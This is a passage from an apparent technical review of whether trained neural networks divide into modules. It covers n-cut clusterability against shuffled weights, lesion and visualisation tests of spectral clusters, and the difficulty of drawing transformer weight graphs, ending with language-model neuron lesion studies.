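Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read every weight exactly, whereas tractography can miss real links in a brain and add false ones. It is harder to decide how low a normalised cut (n-cut) must be to count as evidence of modules. In the founding study, Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. They find that trained networks are typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often, though not always, more clusterable than their own shuffled copies. Even when the difference is highly consistent, it can be small.

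### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues trained multi-layer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They also studied small convolutional networks and larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. They used dropout, which turns off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, in some networks and pruned the small weights in some. Their main comparison uses 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies of each network. Each copy has the same weights in every layer as the original, randomly rearranged within that layer.

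A comparison with random starting weights would be too easy to pass, because training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement, and sizes alone can lower the n-cut. For example, the four-neuron network from the first section has edges of strength 2, 2, 0.1 and 0.1, and its best division into two groups has an n-cut of 0.095. If all four edges were equally strong, the best n-cut would be 1. Shuffling the weights can place the two strong edges in six ways. In two of these, the strong edges join separate pairs of neurons, and the n-cut is again 0.095. In the other four, they share a neuron, and the best n-cut is 1.02. A third of shuffles are therefore as clusterable as the original, so this network would fail the shuffle test despite its obvious modules.

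Larger networks can pass this test easily. For example, a network with eight inputs and eight outputs might have two separate blocks, each with four inputs and four outputs, so that 32 of the 64 possible edges are strong. Only about one shuffle in 750 trillion would produce two such blocks again.

If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, a network would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 per cent, of having a lower n-cut than all 50 of its copies. With the 320 copies that Filan and colleagues used for some comparisons, the chance would be 1 in 321. These probabilities measure how surprising a result is, but not how modular the network is.

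In a trained network, some neurons have much more total edge strength than others in the same layer. Shuffling also largely evens this out, so part of any difference in n-cut could come from that rather than from the modules. A stricter null model would keep each neuron's total strength as well as the layer's weights, much as some of the brain studies kept each node's number of links when they rewired a connectome.

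### How much weight crosses between clusters

Some of the clearest results come from pruned networks trained on MNIST with dropout. With 10 clusters, their n-cut averaged 6.69, compared with 7.42 for the shuffled copies, and each of the 10 networks had a lower n-cut than any of its 320 copies.

Dividing these figures by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of the cluster. This share is 67 per cent in trained networks and 74 per cent in the shuffled copies, and it would be 90 per cent for ten random groups of equal size. The drop from 90 to 74 per cent reflects the sizes of the weights, the sequence of layers and the algorithm's ability to find chance groupings. The arrangement that training produced accounts for the remaining drop of about 7 percentage points.

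Individual links between clusters are still weaker on average than those inside clusters. If each of the ten clusters takes up a tenth of every layer, a tenth of all possible links lie inside clusters. The average strength per possible link is then about 4.5 times as high inside clusters as between them, compared with 3.1 times in the shuffled copies. But there are nine times as many possible links between clusters as inside them, so treating the links between clusters as negligible would mean ignoring about two thirds of the weight in these networks.

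The links between clusters hold a far larger share of the weight in the trained networks than in the two-triangle graph, where their share was 1.5 per cent. In that graph, one could ask whether a tiny share of the weight had a large effect. In the trained networks, the links may matter simply because they hold a lot of weight.

### Where the evidence is weaker

With two clusters, none of 40 multi-layer perceptrons had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies (see the section on mathematics). Layer-depth modes could explain this, and the layer sizes allow a rough check. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the network has about 200,700 possible links from the input to the first hidden layer, 65,500 between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers and 2,600 to the ten outputs. If all links were equally strong, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of 0.34. The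 measured averages were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks.

These numbers are close enough to support the explanation, but they do not prove it, because real weights vary in strength and other divisions could have similar n-cuts. Checking whether the two clusters consist of whole layers would settle the matter. The explanation also fits the better results with 4, 7 and 10 clusters. Each further split by depth raises the n-cut more, because separating a layer in the middle of the network cuts its connections on both sides. The algorithm then has to divide neurons within layers, where shuffling does destroy their arrangement.

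Pruning did not help in small convolutional networks, possibly because the nodes are channels rather than neurons. If an edge stands for a three-by-three slice of a filter, it disappears only when pruning removes all nine weights. Removing 90 per cent of the weights at random would delete 90 per cent of the edges in a perceptron's graph but only 39 per cent of the edges between channels. Pruning might therefore leave much of the channel graph intact, though real pruning removes small weights rather than random ones.

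Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had the opposite problem, the near-zero n-cuts mentioned earlier. With 12 clusters, this happens when eleven small groups are almost disconnected from the network and the twelfth cluster contains everything else, which leaves the main part of the network undivided. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks, discarding results that would have made their networks look more clusterable, so the retraining probably didn't exaggerate their findings. But a low n-cut alone doesn't show that a network divides into modules, so one also has to check the cluster sizes.

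For the ImageNet classifiers, Filan and colleagues leave the final dense layers out of the graph. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers, the dense layers hold nearly 90 per cent of the weights. The dense layers also combine what the channels have detected into a single answer, so a graph of the channels omits this last stage of integration. Depth also makes the modules harder to find. In the idealised model from the mathematics section, the mode separating two modules in a network with 13 layers of nodes comes first only if the modules exchange less than 1.7 per cent of their weight.

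### The halves task

Filan and colleagues also used a task that seems to call for modules. In the halves task, each image contains two digits side by side, and the network must give their sum modulo 10, the remainder after division by 10. For a 7 and a 5, the answer is 2. If all digits are equally common, knowing one digit leaves every answer equally likely, so the network must recognise both digits and combine the results.

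To work out how the n-cut would treat an ideal solution, suppose a network has 784 pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. Each digit has its own reader, made up of 392 pixels and 128 neurons in each of the first three hidden layers. The readers have no links to each other. The fourth hidden layer receives links from both readers and, together with the outputs, forms the combining stage. If all links are equally strong, the n-cuts are as follows.

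| Clusters | Division | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pixels and first hidden layer; all other neurons | 0.28 |
| 2 | One reader; the other reader with the combining stage | 0.29 |
| 3 | Pixels and first hidden layer of one reader; the same for the other reader; all other neurons | 0.42 |
| 3 | First reader; second reader; combining stage | 1.26 |

With two clusters, a split by depth is slightly better than one that separates the readers, even though the readers have no direct links to each other. With three clusters, the division that matches the network's functions has three times the n-cut of one that splits each reader in two. This is because 93 per cent of the combining stage's weight leads to the readers. Neurons that combine information from elsewhere usually have most of their links outside their own group, so a method that looks for groups with few outside links tends to merge them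 with something else.

The n-cut of a network trained on this task therefore can't show by itself whether the network reads the two digits with separate modules. A researcher would have to silence clusters and see which digit the network stops recognising, as in the lesion tests described in the next section.

### A change of activation function

In *Activation Functions*, Aswani and Sethi (2020) used the same n-cut to compare ReLU networks with networks that use the sigmoid function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. They trained eight perceptrons, one for each combination of dataset, activation function and dropout setting (on or off). Each perceptron had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and they divided each into four clusters.

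The sigmoid network had a lower n-cut than the ReLU network in all four comparisons. On MNIST without dropout, its n-cut was 2.10, compared with 2.37 for ReLU. This means that an average of 53 per cent of a cluster's weight connected it to other clusters, compared with 59 per cent for ReLU. The sigmoid network's accuracy was 97 per cent and the ReLU network's was 98 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST with dropout, the n-cut was 1.90 for sigmoid and 2.11 for ReLU, and both networks had an accuracy of 85 per cent.

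Aswani and Sethi also tried a different measure of edge strength. They reasoned that a large weight can distort the algorithm's result if the sending neuron is rarely active, so they recorded every neuron's output on the test images and replaced each weight with the rank correlation between the outputs of the two neurons it joins. All eight n-cuts fell, and those of the sigmoid networks were again lower.

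These results are only suggestive. Each condition had only one network, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gaps. Aswani and Sethi also did not compare the networks with shuffled copies, so the sigmoid networks may simply have a different distribution of edge strengths. They conclude that dropout lowers the n-cut, but it rose from 2.10 to 2.13 for the sigmoid network on MNIST, and from 1.96 to 2.01 for the ReLU network on Fashion-MNIST when edges were correlations.

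### Communities within a layer

In the earlier *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) group the neurons of each layer separately, which avoids splits by depth. They argue that ordinary community detection does not suit layered networks because it assumes that nodes in a community mostly link to one another, whereas neurons in the same layer have no links to one another. This argument applies to groups within one layer, whose links all lead outside the group. It doesn't rule out the clusters of Filan and colleagues, which can include neurons from neighbouring layers and the links between them.

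Watanabe and colleagues put two neurons of a layer in the same community if they receive links from similar neurons and send links to similar neurons. They first train the network with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They then count a link as present only if its weight exceeds a threshold. Each community has a profile that gives the probability that an incoming link comes from each neuron in the previous layer, and that an outgoing link goes to each neuron in the next layer. An algorithm alternates between calculating how probable each neuron's links are under each profile and updating the profiles from these probabilities, until the result settles. They then assign each neuron to its most probable community.

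A simplified diagram then shows the communities and the connections between them. In one version, the diagram connects two communities only if the number of links between them, as a share of all possible links, reaches a second threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, two communities of ten neurons each would need at least five of the hundred possible links, so four links would be left out however strong they were. The first threshold removes weak links and the second removes sparse ones, so the diagram is a poor basis for judging whether either kind matters.

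*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) tests a later version of the method on a case with a known answer. The training data came from three independent networks, each with two hidden layers and 15 neurons per layer. A single network trained on all the data developed three groups of connections, and the method recovered them. This check is useful but easy, because the three parts did not have to work together. Watanabe and colleagues also report that a network's modularity correlates with its error on new data, and suggest using modularity to judge how well training has worked.

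Qian and colleagues also group the neurons of one layer, but they use Laplacian modes. They scale each neuron's incoming weights to the same total length before comparing them, so multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by a constant does not change its links in the graph. This removes part of the scale ambiguity in ReLU networks.

### Ordering neurons by the second mode

The second eigenmode appears in a study of grokking, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026). In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones, then abruptly improves on the new ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 30 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, to add numbers modulo 97. Accuracy on new examples rose fastest at about epoch 145 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and all 30 networks reached 99 per cent between epochs 170 and 182.

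Their graph joins hidden neurons directly and takes its edges from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each pair of neurons, they calculate how much the strength of one changes the effect on the loss of strengthening the other. The edge's strength is the absolute value of this coupling, which is large if the two neurons are active on the same examples and have similar or opposite outgoing weights. Neurons that reinforce each other and neurons that cancel each other are therefore treated the same, as in the ordinary weight graph, but a neuron that is never active has no coupling.

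Chen and colleagues compute the second mode of the unnormalised Laplacian and line up the neurons by their values in it. They then divide the distances along this line into 40 equal intervals and compare the average coupling in each. At epoch 145, the average coupling fell steadily with distance and was 2.1 times as strong in the nearest interval as in the farthest. When the neurons were lined up in random order, the average coupling was the same at every distance.

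The method itself produces some of this decline, because the second mode places strongly coupled neurons as close together as possible. Comparing the result with a random order of the same neurons doesn't show how much. Measuring this effect would require shuffling the couplings themselves, recomputing the second mode and measuring the decline again, as Filan and colleagues did with weights.

A steady decline would not distinguish a smooth chain from two modules either. If the neurons formed two equal modules, the second mode would place one after the other. Nearly all the closest pairs would lie within a module and all the farthest pairs would be in different modules, with the share of pairs in different modules rising gradually in between. To produce a ratio of 2.1, the coupling between the modules would need to be 48 per cent as strong as the coupling inside them, so about a third of the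 total coupling would be between modules. After sorting, the full table of couplings has a band along its diagonal, which fits a chain better than two separate blocks.

Chen and colleagues used a Laplacian mode to arrange neurons in a chain, but did not test for modules. They merged neighbouring neurons into pairs, a technique from statistical physics, and used the change in the couplings to estimate five exponents that describe the transition. The estimates differ from direct measurements by 1 to 10 per cent. This shows that the mode can order neurons usefully, but not that nearby neurons in the chain have the same function.

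### Why transformers are hard to draw

The weight-graph method has been tested mostly on image classifiers, and no one seems to have published the Laplacian modes of a whole transformer's weight graph. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and small perceptrons, which process each token separately. The perceptrons could go into a weight graph as they are, but the attention layers and the connections between layers are harder to include.

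Each head in an attention layer turns every token into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and uses only the sum of the products to set how much attention the first token pays to the second. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves this sum unchanged. Suppose a head has two inputs and copies them into both the query and the key. Its weight graph has two separate pieces, one for each input. After a rotation by 45 degrees, every input has a link of strength 0.71 to every number in the query and the key. The head still computes the same thing, but its graph no longer has any modules. Some ways of encoding word order restrict the possible rotations without removing them all. This ambiguity is worse than the one in ReLU networks, where one can rescale a neuron but not mix it with others.

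The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. If each position in the list has a single node for the whole network, every layer connects to the same nodes and the graph loses the order of the layers. An alternative is to give each position a new node at every layer and link it to the node for the same position at the next layer. These links copy a number unchanged, so their natural strength is 1, but that strength isn't learned and has no clear relation to the strengths of the learned weights. Making these links ten times as strong could pull the clusters towards single positions that run through all the layers.

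A third option is to leave the stream out of the graph and link two neurons in different layers by how closely what one writes to the stream matches what the other reads from it. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change this match. But nearly every pair of neurons matches slightly by accident. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 perceptron neurons each and a stream of 768 numbers. If each neuron read and wrote in a random direction of length one, the absolute value of the match would average about 0.029. Because absolute values can't cancel, the links from one neuron to the 33,792 neurons in other layers would add up to about 970, while a perfect match with one other neuron would add only 1. Accidental links would therefore dominate the graph. One would have to remove them with a threshold, which could also delete weak links that matter.

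Recent work on language models mostly uses graphs other than the weight graph. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), the nodes are whole layers and the edges measure how similar the layers are. Spectral clustering selects layers to merge, and the desired compression determines the number of groups, so it isn't evidence of how many modules the model has. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) computes Laplacian modes for tokens joined by attention. In *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), the nodes are neurons, but the edges are correlations between their activity over 1,000 pieces of text. The method discards correlations weaker than 0.1 before it looks for groups. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) links parts of a model through the skills they have in common, and uses the modes of that table of links instead of those of a Laplacian.

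Golechha and colleagues come closest to clustering a transformer's weights. They divide the inputs and outputs of one weight matrix at a time into matching clusters, which avoids the problem of drawing the whole network as a graph. They measure modularity as the share of the sum of squared weights that lies inside clusters. Squaring gives large weights more influence than they have in the n-cut. With clusters of equal size and no structure, the share would be 1 divided by the number of clusters. The table gives their results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

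| Clusters | Share of squared weight inside clusters | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 16.1% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 12.0% | 12.5% |

With four or more clusters, the shares are close to chance. With two clusters, the share is higher than chance would give for clusters of equal size, but the clusters may be unequal. If one contained 72 per cent of the inputs and outputs and the other 28 per cent, the share expected by chance would also be 60 per cent. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also reached about 60 per cent with two clusters. Golechha and colleagues also grouped weights by how similarly training adjusted them, which gave slightly higher shares, still not far above chance. They describe the clusters as "highly enmeshed".

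This is consistent with the results of Filan and colleagues, whose networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies but still had most of their weight between clusters. Clustering the whole-network graph also makes it easier to keep weight inside clusters, because a cluster can do so simply by containing neighbouring layers. This is impossible when each matrix is clustered alone.

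## Testing whether spectral clusters of neurons have distinct functions

A low n-cut describes how a network is wired but doesn't establish that its clusters have distinct functions. To test whether they do, Hod and colleagues removed clusters one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. Clusters found from the weights alone were often more important than random groups of neurons. But the drop in performance was rarely specific to certain kinds of image, and the tests don't identify a cluster's function.

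### Removing clusters

Hod and colleagues start from an ideal case. In a perfectly modular network, every part of the task is necessary for good performance, and a single group of neurons carries out that part and nothing else. Such a group should have what they call importance, meaning that removing it harms performance, and coherence, meaning that its neurons respond to related features of the input.

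For each network they built the weight graph and a second graph, in which the strength of the edge between two neurons was the squared rank correlation of their activity over a set of images. They clustered each graph once as a whole and once layer by layer, which gave four sets of clusters per network.

A cluster from the whole graph can extend over several layers, so they split each cluster by layer and tested each piece separately. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, so a piece can't appear important just because it is large or lies in a crucial layer. They also excluded pieces that filled a layer, which guards against clusters that reflect only layer depth, since those consist of whole layers. The drawback of splitting clusters is that they never tested a function spread over several layers as a unit.

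To remove a group of neurons, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero. They measured the group's importance by the resulting fall in accuracy on test images. To measure coherence, they calculated this fall separately for each class of image and subtracted the smallest from the largest. For example, if removing a group lowered accuracy by 12 points on sevens, the most affected digit, and by 2 points on the least affected digit, the difference would be 10 points.

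They summarised the results with two statistics. For the Fisher statistic, they ranked each piece among the 20 groups in its comparison and turned the rank into a number p, from 0.025 for the highest importance or coherence to 0.975 for the lowest. For n pieces, the statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ.

F averages 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random groups, and reaches 3.69 if every piece ranks first. High ranks count for much more than low ones, so F would be 1.86 if half the pieces ranked first and the other half last. A high F therefore means that unusually many pieces are important, but not that most are.

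The effect measure is the average over all pieces of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a piece and μ is the average damage from removing its random counterparts. It is 1 if x and μ are always equal, and it can't exceed 2. A value of 1.2 means that removing a typical piece does about one and a half times as much damage as removing its random counterparts.

### Important, but seldom for one class

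The table gives the Fisher statistics for clusters of the whole network, with the weight graph first and the activity graph second. The last column shows a separate test of coherence, explained below.

| Network and images | Importance | Class-specific damage | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.46 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 1.32 / 1.34 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 / 1.73 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 1.10 / 1.09 |
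| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 1.40 | 2.12 / 0.97 | 1.46 / 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.89 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 1.72 / 1.82 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 1.30 | 1.13 / 0.92 | – |

All the importance values in the table are significantly above chance. When Hod and colleagues also clustered layer by layer, 19 of the 20 combinations of network and method passed the significance test. The MNIST perceptron's value of 2.13 would result if 42 per cent of the pieces outranked all their random counterparts and the rest were ranked at random. For VGG-16, that share is 58 per cent.

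Class-specific damage exceeded chance in only two of the 20 combinations, both for VGG on CIFAR-10 with the weight graph. In VGG-16, class-specific damage was well below chance, so removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random channels did.

But a cluster can have a distinct function without being specific to a class. In the halves task, where the answer is the last digit of a sum, suppose one cluster only reads the left digit. Removing it would reduce accuracy to chance, about 10 per cent, for all ten classes. The class range would then be close to zero even though the network is perfectly modular. Clusters that detect edges or textures might also serve nearly every class. The low values are therefore evidence against clusters that each recognise one class, but not against clusters with other functions.

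The typical cluster was not important in every network. Using the weight graph, the effect measure for importance was 1.12 for the MNIST perceptron and 1.21 for VGG-16, but only 0.68 for VGG on CIFAR-10. If all clusters were alike, 0.68 would mean about half the damage of a random group of neurons.

Inactive channels could explain why the CIFAR-10 network has a high Fisher statistic but a low effect measure. Hod and colleagues trained it with a penalty on squared weights, and Filan and colleagues found that such a penalty can leave small groups of neurons effectively disconnected. Suppose half the channels in a layer are inactive, and spectral clustering puts active and inactive channels in separate clusters of equal size. Random groups would contain about equal numbers of both. If damage is proportional to the number of active channels removed, removing an active cluster does twice the damage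 of removing a random group, and removing an inactive cluster does none. The effect measure would then be 0.67 and the Fisher statistic up to 1.86, even if no cluster had a function of its own.

The same explanation could apply to this network's class-specific damage, which has a Fisher statistic of 2.12 but an effect measure of only 0.41. Comparing each cluster with random groups of similar total edge strength would test this explanation.

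A cluster may also have high importance because its neurons are redundant. Suppose a layer has ten neurons in five pairs, and the two neurons in each pair are copies that can replace each other. Removing a pair loses a signal, but removing two neurons at random loses a signal only if they are copies, which happens 1 time in 9. A method that groups copies would therefore find important clusters, but each would do no more than a single neuron could.

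Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the whole explanation. They reason that the activity graph should be better at finding copies, yet its clusters were not consistently more important. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or the weight penalty, which should contain fewer copies. But the lesion test figures they print for these networks are identical to the visualisation test figures, so at least one set is probably a mistake, and this second check is inconclusive.

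### Images that excite a cluster

Hod and colleagues also measured coherence without removing anything. Starting from an arbitrary image, they adjusted the pixels step by step to make the summed inputs of a cluster's neurons as large as possible in absolute value. The total they reached is the visualisation score. The score is high when the neurons respond to related features, because one image can then excite them all without having to compromise between unrelated features.

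The score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 combinations, this time with VGG-19 in place of ResNet18. All four failures on MNIST involved the small convolutional network. Most of the differences were small. For VGG-16 with the weight graph, the effect measure was 1.04, which means the score was about 9 per cent above that of random groups. But for VGG on CIFAR-10 with the activity graph, it was 1.33, which means the score was about twice that of random groups. Neurons with correlated activity are easier to excite together, so the score is a less independent test of the activity graph than of the weight graph.

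They also fed each image back into the network that produced it and checked whether the network confidently assigned it to one class. The network seldom did this more for images from clusters than for images from random groups of neurons, which agrees with the lesion tests.

Hod and colleagues see no clear overall difference between the weight graph and the activity graph. The weights alone can therefore be used to identify important groups of neurons about as well as recorded activity can, at least in these image classifiers. However, the activity graph was clearly better for visualisation scores on CIFAR-10.

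One small experiment comes closer to identifying a function. Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons on the halves task and correlated the activity of each first-layer cluster with each pixel. Almost every cluster depended mainly on one half of the image, while random groups of neurons were less selective. Clustering by weights tends to group neurons strongly connected to the same pixels anyway, because pixels are nodes in the weight graph. Still, many first-layer neurons must specialise in one half, because otherwise no grouping could produce such selective clusters.

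Hod and colleagues also describe how a network could combine the two digits. Suppose ten neurons signal the left digit and ten signal the right one. A layer of 100 neurons can then have one neuron for each pair of digits, with a bias of −1 and a link of weight 1 from the neuron for each digit in the pair. It receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both digits are present and at most 0 otherwise, so only the neuron for the correct pair is active, and it activates the output for the correct sum. Because these links aren't weak, integration doesn't have to depend on weak links, though trained networks may not use this solution.

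### Shared inputs or shared effects

The lesion tests measure how a group affects the output, while the visualisation tests measure how it responds to the input. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested whether these two definitions of function lead to the same modules. They trained 270 perceptrons on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy.

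They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in four ways, each with and without normalisation. Two upstream measures capture whether the neurons' activity varies together over the test images and whether the same small pixel changes affect both. Two downstream measures capture whether changing either neuron has similar effects on the network's outputs and whether changing one alters the effect of changing the other on the loss. They then grouped the neurons to maximise the share of similarity that falls within clusters, minus the share expected by chance.

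Clusters from different upstream measures generally agreed with one another, as did clusters from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks and found that training had reduced this disagreement only slightly. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training, whereas much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

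The weight graph treats incoming and outgoing links alike, which is a problem when neurons' inputs and effects suggest different modules. Suppose hidden neurons 1 and 2 receive input A, and neurons 3 and 4 receive input B. Neurons 1 and 3 feed output X, and neurons 2 and 4 feed output Y. Grouping the neurons by input gives the modules {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping them by effect gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

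If all the weights are 1, the weight graph is a ring of eight nodes: A, 1, X, 3, B, 4, Y, 2 and back to A. Every cut into two runs of four adjacent nodes has an n-cut of 0.5, so grouping neurons by input scores the same as grouping them by output. If the incoming weights are 2 and the outgoing ones 1, the best cut groups neurons by input, with an n-cut of 0.33. Halving every incoming weight and doubling every outgoing one leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but the best cut then groups neurons by output. In this network, the scale of the weights alone determines which kind of module spectral clustering finds.

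Real networks are less symmetrical, and some clusters may be coherent in both senses. But a cluster that fails one of Hod's tests may be a module of the other kind. A directed graph, or separate graphs for incoming and outgoing weights, would at least show which kind of similarity a cluster reflects.

Lange and colleagues had also predicted that dropout would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons, but it increased modularity more than any other form of regularisation they tried. They attribute this to groups of neurons becoming near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network still works when dropout removes one of them. They suggest this may also explain why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable. If so, part of the clusterability in the networks trained with dropout comes from redundant neurons rather than from clusters with distinct functions.

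### Communities of weight matrices in language models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), Bhandari, Chen and Gao tested groups of language model components by training them. They use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, such as one that an attention layer uses to make its queries. They studied three related models: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna.

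They build their graph from tasks rather than from the weights that connect neurons. They took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and had ChatGPT 3.5 list the cognitive skills each question requires. For each dataset, they then pruned the model with a method that estimates how much every weight contributes to performance. They count a matrix as important for a dataset if it keeps a large share of its weights and pruning changes the model's accuracy little. Combining the two steps gives every matrix a score for every skill. To link two matrices, they multiply the matrices' scores for each skill and add up the products.

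They grouped the matrices with the Louvain method, which looks for groups with more internal links than expected by chance. Two matrices can have a strong link in this graph even if they lie far apart in the model and no weight connects them. Because all the scores are zero or positive, two matrices that matter for every skill also have a strong link, even though they aren't specialised.

The communities had significantly different mixtures of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they share, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory or language. Agreement was between about −0.05 and 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

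They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on datasets matched to a community's skills. In separate runs, they updated only the matching community, an equally large random set of matrices, or all the matrices. Updating the matching community changed the weights most, but did not clearly improve accuracy over updating the random set. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

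This is evidence against strong specialisation at the level of whole matrices, but it doesn't rule out smaller modules. Each matrix holds millions of weights, which can belong to neurons with different functions. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs it. A random set of matrices may adapt just as well.

### Lesion tests in language models

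More recent lesion tests find clearer specialisation among individual neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron, then selected the top 0.1 per cent for each task.

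They then replaced the selected neurons' activity with the activity from the other problem of the pair, and tested the model on all the other tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
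| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disabling each group of neurons mainly harms performance in that group's own domain. This is stronger evidence of distinct functions than showing only that each group is important, because disabling neurons that the whole model depends on would harm performance in every domain. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity gave similar results. GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not for the three kinds of reasoning.

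However, Han and colleagues chose the neurons by function and did not test whether neurons in the same domain are strongly linked. Their results show that functional groups exist, but not that the eigenmodes of a weight graph would find them.

Two more studies select neurons by function before removing them. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1 per cent of a model's neurons, chosen for their relation to grammar, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2 per cent of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6 per cent. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), removing neurons associated with a culture harmed predictions most on text about that culture, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

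Groups of neurons found without task labels are more comparable to spectral clusters. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the activity of three language models into independent components, as neuroscientists do with brain scans. Removing certain components, which typically contained less than 2 per cent of the neurons, significantly impaired the models. This shows that these components matter, but not that each has a different function.

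Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, compared spectral clustering of neuron activity with other ways of finding modules. With ten modules in Qwen2.5-7B, a simple classifier identified the type of task from the modules' average activity with 61 per cent accuracy for spectral clustering, 71 per cent for k-means and 75 per cent for their own method. These results are based on activity rather than weights, and they show only that the modules carry information about the task. A lesion test would be needed to show that the model uses that information.

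Shilov and colleagues use the most demanding tests. Their groups consist of neurons that often matter for the same predictions. For a given prompt, a group passes if removing it changes the prediction substantially and removing the other perceptron neurons in the same layers changes the prediction little. They also require that removing nearly all the perceptron neurons in those layers would change the prediction. Otherwise, a group could pass the second test because its layers didn't matter.

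Shilov and colleagues compared the real groups with groups made by shuffling neurons between them within each layer. At least one real group passed all three tests on 9.9 per cent of new prompts, compared with 2.9 per cent for the shuffled groups. The shuffling kept each group's size and layers, and the number of groups each neuron belonged to. This is a stricter control than Hod's random groups, because neurons that matter for many predictions appear equally often in the real and shuffled groups.

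None of these tests removes clusters found from the weights. No one seems to have run such a test on language models, partly because a transformer has no obvious weight graph.

### Limits of lesions

A lesion can show that a network depends on a group of neurons, but not what the group contributes. Suppose a group has the same output for every input. It carries no information, yet removing it shifts the sums in the next layer and could make the network's answers wrong. Hod and colleagues removed neurons by setting their weights to zero, so some of the importance they measured may come from this shift. Replacing each neuron's output with its average across inputs would avoid it.

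Lesions can also miss a function. If two groups do the same job and either can replace the other, removing one has little effect. Shilov and colleagues found such redundancy within their six-neuron group for words after "an". They removed nearly all the other perceptron neurons in the group's layers, then removed members of the group and measured how far the predictions diverged from the intact model's. The divergence was about 0.06 with all six neurons in place and no more than 0.07 after removing any one of them, so a test of single neurons would have missed the group. It rose to 0.65 after removing a certain two, 2.20 after removing a third as well, and 4.56 after removing all six. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one key neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

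Accuracy also can't always distinguish one function from another. In an ideal network for the halves task, removing the neurons that process the left digit lowers accuracy to about 10 per cent, and so does removing those that process the right digit. Changing one digit at a time and checking whether the output changes would tell the two groups apart. Without the neurons for the left digit, the network should respond only to changes in the right digit.

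Removing neurons is even less informative about the links between groups, because it also removes all of those neurons' links. In the halves task, accuracy would fall to about 10 per cent whether one removed the left reader, removed the stage that combines the digits, or cut only the links between them. To measure what the links contribute, one has to cut them and leave the neurons on both sides in place.

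## Training networks to be modular and varying the links between modules

Experimenters who build modules into a network know where the modules are. They can also choose how many links join the modules and train a new network for each number. Clusters found in an already trained network differ in size, depth and total weight as well as in their links, so observation alone can't separate the effects of the links from those of the other differences.

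### Two modules and a chosen number of links

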